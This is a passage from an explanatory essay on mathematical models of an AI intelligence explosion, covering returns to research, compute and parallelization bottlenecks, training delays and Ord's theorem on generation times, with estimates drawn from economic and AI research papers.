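R has two upper limits. It can't exceed the combined supply of human and machine labor, which eventually grows as A^η. It also can't exceed the human bottleneck, L(1 - f)^(-1/(1-σ)) for L human researchers, which grows as A^(μ/(1-σ)). In the long run R grows as the slower of these two. If m is the smaller exponent, then dA/dt grows as A^(1 + λm - β), and the familiar result for powers gives a singularity exactly when λm is above β. That requires both

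λη > β and λμ/(1 - σ) > β

Neither condition can make up for the other. If efficiency improves but capability hardly does, machines finish their own tasks quickly, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the machine workforce doesn't grow to sustain acceleration.

### What the data imply

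Tadepalli calls λη/β the efficiency returns and λμ/(β(1 - σ)) the capability returns, and both must be above 1. Historical growth rates are enough to estimate them. The rates here are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year. Efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and research staff at frontier laboratories grew at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, the estimate used earlier as a counterpart of Moravec's exponent.

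Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2023 onward, time horizons doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computation. Estimating the share of research that models can automate also requires knowing how much of the work consists of long tasks. In a fit to METR's own tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

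These figures imply that software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year. The capability returns are 3.45 with σ = 0.61, far above the threshold, and would still be about 1.35 with σ = 0, where every task is indispensable. The usual bottleneck argument is therefore weaker than it looks if automation proceeds at this pace.

The weak point is the fit to long tasks, which uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4 with σ = 0.61 and about 0.5 with σ = 0. The method also treats length as the only obstacle to automation. If 1% of research tasks could not be automated for some other reason, f would never pass 99%, and there would be no singularity. The ceiling on research speed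 would still be 100 times the human pace with σ = 0 and over 100,000 times with σ = 0.61.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. A more informative result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. In this model, slow progress in making AI cheaper to run is a likelier obstacle than the tasks that only people can do.

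The four estimates of that speed range from 0.09 to 1.17, and 0.92 is their weighted average. Knowing the true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing σ would remove only 2%. The central estimate is close enough to the threshold that a 6% reduction in efficiency returns would prevent the explosion.

Companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this share is a fair measure of f, a fixed 26% would limit progress to 1.35 times the human pace when every task is indispensable, and to 2.2 times with σ = 0.61. With a weighted product, the same 26% would lead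 to a singularity within four time units of V = 1. The increase from 1% to 26% in five months matters more than either limit, because both limits rise with f.

Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but add that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research. No one has directly estimated σ for human and AI researchers either, and Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy.

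The nearest evidence concerns a different pair of inputs, research labor and the computation used for training runs and experiments. Tadepalli cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computation, and about zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. If the lower figure is right, even an all-machine research staff would have to wait for computers to run its experiments. Tadepalli's model omits this bottleneck.

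## Diminishing returns to research

In November 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, discussed Moravec's equations. Finney's doubts about V = W² concerned both diminishing returns and coordination. Billy Brown replied that returns would not diminish "anytime soon". He thought making faster computers was more like making factories more efficient, where engineers have many ways around a physical obstacle, than like making faster airplanes.

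Hanson's more serious objection was that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" into growth. Anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and the best way to choose between them is by how well they explain past growth.

Economists usually assume that each input to growth has diminishing returns on its own, but that all the inputs increased together may not. In Hanson's example, the rate of growth is a product of inputs, each raised to an exponent below 1. If the exponents add up to more than 1, doubling every input more than doubles the rate. A new technology such as AI can therefore make growth explosive by turning a fixed input into one that grows with the rest.

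### Jones's equation

Most recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = d · L^a · A^(1-b)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and d is a constant. Tadepalli's model has the same form, with λ in place of a and β in place of b. So a again allows for duplicated effort, and b for ideas getting harder to find. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a technology that is four times better needs twice as many researchers to keep improving by the same percentage each year.

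With a fixed number of researchers and b above zero, A grows only as a power of time, roughly t^(1/b). Exponential progress then requires a growing research workforce. Ord explains that Jones had a feedback loop in mind, since better technology had allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow. Ord also cites a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations gave a hyperbola.

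That loop weakened once richer societies stopped having more children, but AI could restore it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power available for research. The number of AI researchers that C can run is proportional to C · A, so putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = d · C^a · A^(1+a-b)

The returns exponent is 1 + a - b. With C fixed, a finite-time singularity occurs exactly when a is greater than b. This is again Hanson's condition that the exponents on labor and technology, here a and 1 - b, add up to more than 1.

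The equation includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labor explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Moravec's equation and the history of Moore's law

Moravec's combined model is the case a = 1 and b = 0, in which there is no duplicated effort and ideas never get harder to find. With L = 1 + V for people and computers together, Jones's equation becomes dV/dt = V(1 + V), and the returns exponent is 2.

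His weaker rules for turning knowledge into computing power fit the same equation. If V = W^p and dW/dt = 1 + V, the chain rule gives

dV/dt = p · V^(1-1/p) · (1 + V)

so b is 1/p. Moravec's V = W², for example, is the case b = 0.5. Whether knowledge loses its effect on computing power or new ideas become harder to find, the curve for V is the same.

The humans-only equation is easier to test because it implies that a constant number of people can sustain Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

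If a is 1, b can be estimated from the roughly 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for a given percentage gain in chip density. That number grows as A^b, where A is chip density. Density doubled every two years for about 43 years, which is roughly a three-million-fold increase. Three million to the power 0.19 is about 18, so b is about 0.19. With a constant research staff, the same equation would have produced only about a 1,100-fold improvement over that period.

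This is a large error in Moravec's account of the past, but it affects his singularity surprisingly little. The table keeps a at 1 and starts at parity, when people alone, working at the pace they have reached by then, could double computing power in two years.

| b | Returns exponent | Time from parity to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Moravec) | 2 | 2 years |
| 0.19 (Moore's law) | 1.81 | 2.6 years |
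| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | Never |

The figure of 0.19 is probably too low if better design software did a growing share of the work, because a count of researchers leaves out the software's contribution. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) also cites a critique by Guzey and colleagues, who found Bloom's results sensitive to the choice of research measure, especially for Moore's law.

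### Different numbers called "returns"

Papers on this subject use r for different quantities. Erdil and colleagues define the returns to research as r = a/b. When both technology and research inputs grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of inputs. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + a - b. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but they give different values on either side of it. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2 by the first definition and 1.1 by the second. In Moravec's model, r is infinite by the first definition and 2 by the second.

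The estimates below all use r = a/b.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a third quantity, modeled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. Burtsev first divides the gain that better AI brings to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. When capability is the logarithm of A, this ratio is a/b in Jones's equation. He then multiplies the ratio by the fraction of the gain that survives testing and integration into the next system. A laboratory with a/b = 1.5 that can use only 60% of the gain has a reproduction number of 0.9, so its gains die out.

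Neither C nor d affects the threshold, so buying more chips or hiring better people can make progress much faster without making it self-sustaining. Burtsev warns that a steep capability curve is not evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

The ratio a/b determines whether growth explodes, and the difference a - b determines how soon. Each doubling of A takes 1/2^(a-b) as long as the one before. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a month. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the singularity comes after 15 months. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, a/b is still 1.2, but the singularity comes after 29 months.

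### Estimating the returns

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues put b at 3.1, assuming a is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41% a year) by the growth of research inputs (5.15% a year) gives a similar figure, 0.27.

Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data with a model that allows for random fluctuations, and estimated *r* = 0.245. They then fitted the model to 100 simulated versions of the data to see how much the estimate varied. In six of these fits, *a* was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Excluding those cases, the estimate of *r* was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

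Even that precision depends on assuming that the number of researchers matters. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a = 0 at the usual level of statistical significance, and they concluded that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity.

Research inputs and productivity also rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are about as useful for separating a from b as three independent observations. Such data might give a reasonable value for r, but they provide almost no information about a - b, and therefore about the date of a singularity.

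Chess programs offer cleaner data. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, an open-source program, from 2013 to 2024, treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of software efficiency. They estimated r at 0.825. If AI research had similar returns, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last, and software improvements alone would not cause explosive growth.

Estimates for AI software are more compatible with an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on values of r above 1, but their range of estimates also includes values below 1, and they consider the measures of research effort and progress very imperfect.

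Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare two growth rates. If software improves faster than research effort has been growing, they expect AI researchers to overcome diminishing returns. This amounts to asking whether r is above 1. For the speed of software progress, they collected measurements of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves:

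- about 16 months for training image-recognition systems
- 4 to 6 months for language translation
- 4 months for the game of Go and 25 days for the video game Dota
- about 8 months for training language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months
- about 3.6 months for the cost of running language models, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins

They settle on six months for language models. For the growth of research effort, Tadepalli's figure for staff at frontier laboratories is 0.86 a year, which means a doubling every 9.7 months. Combining it with these speeds gives the following values of r.

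| Doubling time of software efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.69 |
| 8 months | 1.21 |
| 6 months | 1.61 |
| 5 months | 1.93 |
| 3.6 months | 2.69 |

The uncertainty in one of these measurements, the training efficiency of language models, is large enough that r could be well below the threshold or nearly twice it. The staff figure is no more certain. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count, such as the people working on leading chess programs, often grows much faster than a broad one, such as everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count then gives a lower r for the same progress. Which count is right for AI is hard to say, because frontier laboratories use ideas from university researchers they don't employ.

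Measures of efficiency also leave out much of what AI researchers achieve. Eth and Davidson argue that new capabilities have done more to make AI useful than more efficient versions of old ones have. Counting these new capabilities would raise r, but no one has a good way to measure them.

A value above 1 doesn't determine how large the explosion would be, because returns could fall as software approaches its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than a year through better software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both software and added computing power.

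### Feedback between several technologies

A technology whose own returns are below 1 can still contribute to explosive growth if it speeds up research on other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, and higher output creates a financial one by paying for more research. Growth is explosive if the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds the diminishing returns.

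Two technologies are enough to see how the first loop works. Suppose AI does all software research and a fraction f of hardware research, so that the exponent on AI labor in hardware research is f times its usual value. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labor, and each field has its own diminishing returns. If r₁ is the returns to software research and r₂ the returns to hardware research, Jones's equation for the pair gives a singularity exactly when

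r₁ + f · r₂ > 1

The returns to software and hardware research add together, so neither has to pass the threshold of 1 alone. With the chess estimate of 0.825 for software, the software loop dies out by itself. For hardware, Moore's law gives b = 0.19 and r₂ of about 5.2, so automating only 5% of hardware research adds 0.26 and brings the total to 1.08.

Davidson and colleagues obtain a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, if automation advances fast enough.

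The most doubtful assumption in the two-technology example is the high returns to hardware research. The estimate comes from decades when chip companies could keep shrinking transistors, and it doesn't account for the time needed to build factories. If r₂ were 2 instead of 5.2, AI would still have to do only about 9% of hardware research.

Burtsev finds the same effect between organizations. An explosion can occur across the industry even if no laboratory has a reproduction number above 1, as long as improvements made at one laboratory raise productivity at others and some of the benefit returns. Estimates based on a single company may therefore miss it.

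### Computing power for experiments

In Jones's equation, labor is the only research input. But AI researchers also run experiments, and a million additional AI workers can't run more of them on a fixed number of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate over whether this would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

The objection affects the estimates of r as well as the forecast. While software was improving, laboratories were adding both chips and people. Counting only the people attributes to them progress that was made possible by the extra experiments run on those chips.

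Suppose that labor and computing power combine as a weighted product with equal weights, and that computing power for experiments quadrupled every year. Staff growth of 0.86 a year and a six-month doubling time for software gave r = 1.61. Including the growth in computing power reduces r to 1.23. If computing power then stops growing, AI labor acts only through the labor half of the research input, and the effective returns fall to 0.62, which is too low for an explosion even though the historical data are the same.

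The main reply is that better software also reduces the computation experiments need. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have historically done this for both experiments and training runs. In 2019, for instance, training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computation than in 2012. If the computation needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as software efficiency rises, a fixed number of chips can run proportionally more experiments, and the returns in the example go back to 1.23. The returns stay above 1 as long as the computation needed falls at least 62% as fast as efficiency rises.

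Whether better software reduces the compute needed for experiments depends on which experiments matter. Experiments on a small model need less compute as software improves, but tests at the scale of the largest current model may not, because the largest model keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu's two elasticities differ because they reflect different assumptions about which experiments matter. If the lower one is right, additional AI workers soon add nothing, and the feedback loop depends entirely on reducing the compute needed for experiments.

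### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation accounts for duplicated effort, but it still allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double within ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because the engineers have to identify, implement and test improvements in sequence.

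Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the amount of research effort that people or machines can usefully apply at once. Better tools for dividing and recombining work raise the ceiling over time. If the ceiling rises as A^q, with q below 1, then aq replaces a in the returns exponent, and a singularity requires aq > b.

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but aq is still above b, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If aq equals b, growth is only exponential. An r of 1.2 leaves little margin, since an explosion would require the ceiling to rise more than 83% as fast as software efficiency.

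AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

No one has estimated q. Past growth rates can't be used to estimate it if the ceiling was never reached, and Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. He proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The experiment would show the team size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

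### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of diminishing returns in other words in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* presents it, his equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the effort that people and machines apply to improving a system, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. If people contribute a constant effort c and the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, then O = c + I. In this case, Bostrom's "crossover", after which the system contributes most of the effort, is Moravec's parity.

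Everything depends on R. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes

dI/dt = I(c + I)

which is Moravec's combined equation, with c in place of 1. More generally, setting R equal to I^(b-1) gives Jones's equation with a = 1.

| Recalcitrance | b | Growth of I |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 0 | Singularity (Moravec's curve) |
| Falls as 1/sqrt(I) | 0.5 | Singularity, but later |
| Constant | 1 | Exponential |
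| Rises in proportion to I | 2 | Approaches a straight line |

Recalcitrance falls in the second row even though b is positive, which means that ideas are getting harder to find. Both can happen because recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence, while b describes the effort needed to add one percent. As I grows, one percent becomes a larger amount, so a unit can get easier to add while a percentage gain gets harder.

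Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance could easily rise, because a system might make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, which Benthall accepts as an intelligence explosion, but recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives only linear growth. This is correct, though linear growth requires very steep diminishing returns, corresponding to r = 0.5 with a = 1. That value of r is lower than the estimates for chess and AI software but higher than those for the whole American economy.

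Benthall also gives a reason to expect high recalcitrance. Intelligence requires prediction, and an ideal predictor that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule could improve in only four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior (its beliefs before seeing any data), but it can't choose one intelligently, because any good reason for the choice would have to come from data. It could also collect more data, which has no obvious limit but depends on the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own code.

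The argument shows that limits exist, but not that current systems are near them. The 44-fold saving in image recognition came from changes to software. The point about priors is also weaker for real systems than for the ideal one. AI researchers often replace a network design, and the assumptions built into it, with one that worked better in earlier experiments, and a machine doing AI research could do the same.

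Yudkowsky argued for a similar change of emphasis, from whether an intelligence explosion is possible to how large the returns are. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which an effort w yields an improvement of only log(w). An effort of 1,000 units yields an improvement of 6.91. Adding that to the original effort and trying again raises the improvement only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

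Growth fizzles only if the original effort is applied just once. If a research staff works at a steady pace, its total effort keeps growing, and so does the logarithm of that effort. Under Moravec's V = exp(W), computing power then grows linearly if only people do the research. If computers also contribute effort in proportion to V, computing power grows exponentially, as it did with Rescher's law.

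## The time one round of improvement takes

Moravec's equation dW/dt = 1 + V has today's computers speed up today's progress, with no delay for designing, building or installing the next ones. If humans alone would double computing power every two years, the combined model takes it from a thousand to a million times its parity level in 1.05 days. The first of those ten doublings takes about half a day and the last takes a minute and a half. A chip factory needs weeks or months to process a single silicon wafer, so nobody could manufacture even one new generation of chips in the time the model allows for all ten doublings.

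Ord calls the missing quantity the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is how long one round of the loop takes, from using a system to having its improved successor. Every feedback loop has a generation time. When a microphone stands 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone again. Continuous equations describe such short steps well enough, but rounds of AI improvement can take months or years.

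### Growth in steps

A difference equation gives capability after each round in terms of capability before it. For the hyperbola's equation, dA/dt = A², the step version is

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

If A starts at 1, its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, and A has 209 digits after ten rounds. This growth is double-exponential, but it has no singularity, because each round adds a finite amount and A is therefore finite after any finite number of rounds.

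The argument works for any growth rule. With computers alone, Moravec's W grows at the rate exp(W), which in steps takes it from 0 to 1, 3.7, 44.9 and then about 3 × 10^19. Only a narrow range of the continuous equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time, whereas in steps every rule that increases more than proportionally with A produces it.

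Shorter rounds bring the steps closer to the continuous curve. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds per unit of time and each adds 0.001 · A². At t = 1, where the hyperbola becomes infinite, A is only about 190. Twenty rounds later, at t = 1.02, it has thousands of digits. A never becomes infinite, but with rounds this short, that makes no practical difference.

### A fixed delay

We can also keep the continuous equation and make computers contribute late. If it takes a time T for new knowledge to become working computers, Moravec's combined equation becomes

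dW/dt = 1 + exp(W(t - T))

We can show that this has no singularity by dividing the future into intervals of length T. During the first interval, W(t - T) refers to dates before the start, when W was finite, so the growth rate is bounded and W rises by a finite amount. The same reasoning then applies to the second interval, where W(t - T) refers to dates in the first, and to each later interval in turn. Any future date is a finite number of intervals away, so W is finite on every date.

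For example, suppose T = 1 and W was 0 (parity) at all times up to t = 0. In the first interval the growth rate is 1 + exp(0) = 2, so W = 2t. In the second it is 1 + exp(2(t - 1)), which takes W from 2 to 6.2.

| t | W | Computing power V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 490 |
| 3 | 83 | 10^36 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^33 | A number with about 10^33 digits |

Without the delay, the singularity would come at t = 0.69.

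A short delay has little effect at first. With a two-year doubling time and a three-month delay, the contributing computers are about 8% slower than the newest ones, which postpones the whole curve by about three months. The delay becomes serious when computing power doubles in less than three months. On Moravec's original curve, this begins 4.6 months before the singularity, so his equation is unreliable after that, even if all his other assumptions hold.

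### When some feedback arrives early

The interval argument fails if any of the feedback is immediate. Suppose that 99% of the machine term is delayed but 1% acts immediately. Then dW/dt is at least 1 + 0.01V. With a two-year doubling time, the singularity comes at most 13.3 years after V = 1, however long the other 99% is delayed. A delay can even make a singularity possible. *Delay-induced blow-up in a planar oscillation model* (2018) presents a simple oscillator that can reach infinity in finite time only if it has a delay.

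More realistically, improvements take different lengths of time to pay off. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, studied growth that depends on a weighted total of past feedback, with one weight for each lag. They assume the weight at zero lag is positive, so some feedback is arbitrarily fast. In that case, every power above 1 still gives a singularity, whatever the other weights are.

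Lags affect logarithmic rates more. A feedback rate of x log x gives double-exponential growth without a lag, but only about exp(ct²) with one, where c is a constant. For rates of the form x(log x)^p, the threshold for a singularity is p > 1 without a lag and, by Appleby and Patterson's test, p > 2 with one.

In *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, Ichida (2026) proves that when the weights decline exponentially with the lag, any power above 1 gives a singularity, however long the average lag. The final approach is also steeper than on the ordinary hyperbola. When the power is 2, cutting the remaining time to a tenth multiplies the quantity by 1,000 instead of 10. In a later paper, Ichida shows that spreading the feedback out in this way can't create a singularity if the same feedback acting at once wouldn't.

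A singularity is possible if improvements take three months to pay off on average, but not if every improvement takes at least one second. Measuring how long a typical improvement takes to pay off therefore can't show whether a singularity is possible.

### Ord's theorem

So far each round or delay has had a fixed length, but better AI could also make the rounds shorter. Let T(n) be the duration of the nth round and A(n) the capability after it. Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, states that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

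- the durations T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ... add up to a finite total
- A(n) grows past every finite level

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition.

If the durations of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date. If capability never passes some level, even infinitely many rounds can't make it infinite. If the durations have a finite total and capability has no upper limit, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

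Solomonoff's halving times pass the first test because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to 4. Durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their total grows without limit, roughly as log n. The dividing line for durations is the same as in the blow-up test, with n in place of x.

Ord gives two contrasting examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the durations shrink too slowly. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity even though the round adds only 1/n to A.

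The first process has no singularity, but if it starts at A = 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all by t = 2.1. The second process reaches its singularity at about t = 100.6, and one unit of time before that, A has gained only about 461. The first process is therefore far more worrying for anyone concerned about the consequences of rapid growth.

Ord also concludes that exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short of the other. This is true once both sequences are given, but in a real loop the durations depend on capability. Suppose a round takes 1/log₂ A, with A = 2 at the start. If each round doubles A, the durations are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity. If each round squares A, they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the singularity comes at t = 2. Bigger gains per round can therefore create a singularity by making later rounds shorter.

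The delay equation gives a similar result if the delay can shrink. If dA/dt = A(t - T)² and T always equals the time left before the singularity, then A is 4 divided by the time left, compared with 1 divided by the time left when there is no delay. The singularity still occurs, but from any given level of A it is four times as far away as it would be without the delay.

### Doubling times can shrink while rounds stay the same length

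Doubling times are easier to measure than generation times (the time one round takes), and the two are easy to confuse. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If capability follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and each round takes exactly a year, the doubling time shrinks while the generation time stays the same.

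| Year | Growth in the year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 2 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 43-fold | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 1,807-fold | 1.1 months |

The doubling time heads toward zero, but a process with year-long rounds can't have a singularity. An observer who saw only the last column might expect one within months.

The pace of new releases is also a poor measure of how long one round of improvement takes. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that in September 2026 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind pointed to Gemini versions released only weeks apart as a sign that improvement may be speeding up. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, later credited the faster pace to AI that helps to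 develop its successors. But he also traced much of the improvement in Gemini 4 to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. If so, part of a round takes half a year even though new models appear every few weeks.

Overlapping training runs let a company release models more often than gains can compound. A company that starts a three-month run every month releases twelve models a year, but each model can benefit only from models finished before its own run began, so gains can compound at most four times a year. Overlap makes progress smoother and can make it faster, but it doesn't remove the minimum delay, so the interval argument still rules out a singularity.

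Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long initial training run) and the reinforcement learning that follows. This would help, though a single average would hide the fastest loops.

### Chips, models and software around the model

In Ord's examples, one round of improvement takes anywhere from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Designing better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organization Forethought, likewise gives software the shortest lags and chip production the longest, because chip production requires new factories.

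The most obvious objection to a minimum generation time is that some improvement loops are very short. Ord replies that each of these covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will probably run out of improvements. The fast loop can then restart only when a better model arrives, so the slower loop limits the overall rate of progress. This seems right for current scaffolds, but it is a judgment about how much the fast loops can achieve and doesn't follow from the theorem. A fast loop that raised research speed a hundredfold before stalling would matter a great deal, even without a singularity.

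Speeding up one part of a loop may also do little to shorten the whole loop. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, but this cut the total training time by only about 1%. If the first round took three months and each later round were 1% shorter than the last, the Zeno condition would hold, but the rounds would add up to 25 years. If each were 10% shorter, they would add up to two and a half years.

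### Retraining a model from scratch

Some software improvements can be used within minutes, but many help only once someone trains a new model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether this would stop a software-driven intelligence explosion. He estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, with one to two years between such models.

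Davidson answers that efficiency gains can also shorten training. Developers normally use a doubling of efficiency to train a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable one with half the computation, and so in half the time. Davidson's central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about six doublings of software instead of five. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, it takes two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions most.

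This meets the Zeno condition only if training time can keep halving. Seventeen halvings would turn a three-month run into a one-minute run. Davidson notes that the calculation assumes enough of the training can be done in parallel, and that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. A lower limit well above one minute seems very likely, because training consists of many updates that each start from the result of the one before, and developers also have to test the finished model. Ord also expects the savings that Eth and Davidson describe to run out.

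Davidson also built a simple numerical model in which AI has just taken over all AI research and algorithmic efficiency doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in this model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
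| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the numerical model, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with about 20% longer in the first calculation. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along, while the numerical model begins with research suddenly ten times faster and training runs as long as before. Retraining would therefore slow the explosion less if automation were gradual. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a version in which developers use some software progress to speed up training, and its main conclusion stays the same.

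The numerical model can't show whether retraining prevents a singularity, because it has no minimum generation time. Half of the computing power goes into one continuous training run, and any gains from that run make the AI more productive immediately. The lag is long on average, but some of the feedback is instantaneous, and singularities survive in that case. A version with separate training runs of some minimum length could have no singularity.

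### Four phases of growth

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If each round improves capability by a fixed percentage and the rounds eventually stop getting shorter, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
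3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

A small example shows the change from the second phase to the third. Suppose each round doubles capability and the first takes 12 months. If every round is 10% shorter than the last, a singularity occurs after ten years. In a second version, one month of each round can't be shortened, and only the remaining 11 months shrink by 10% a round.

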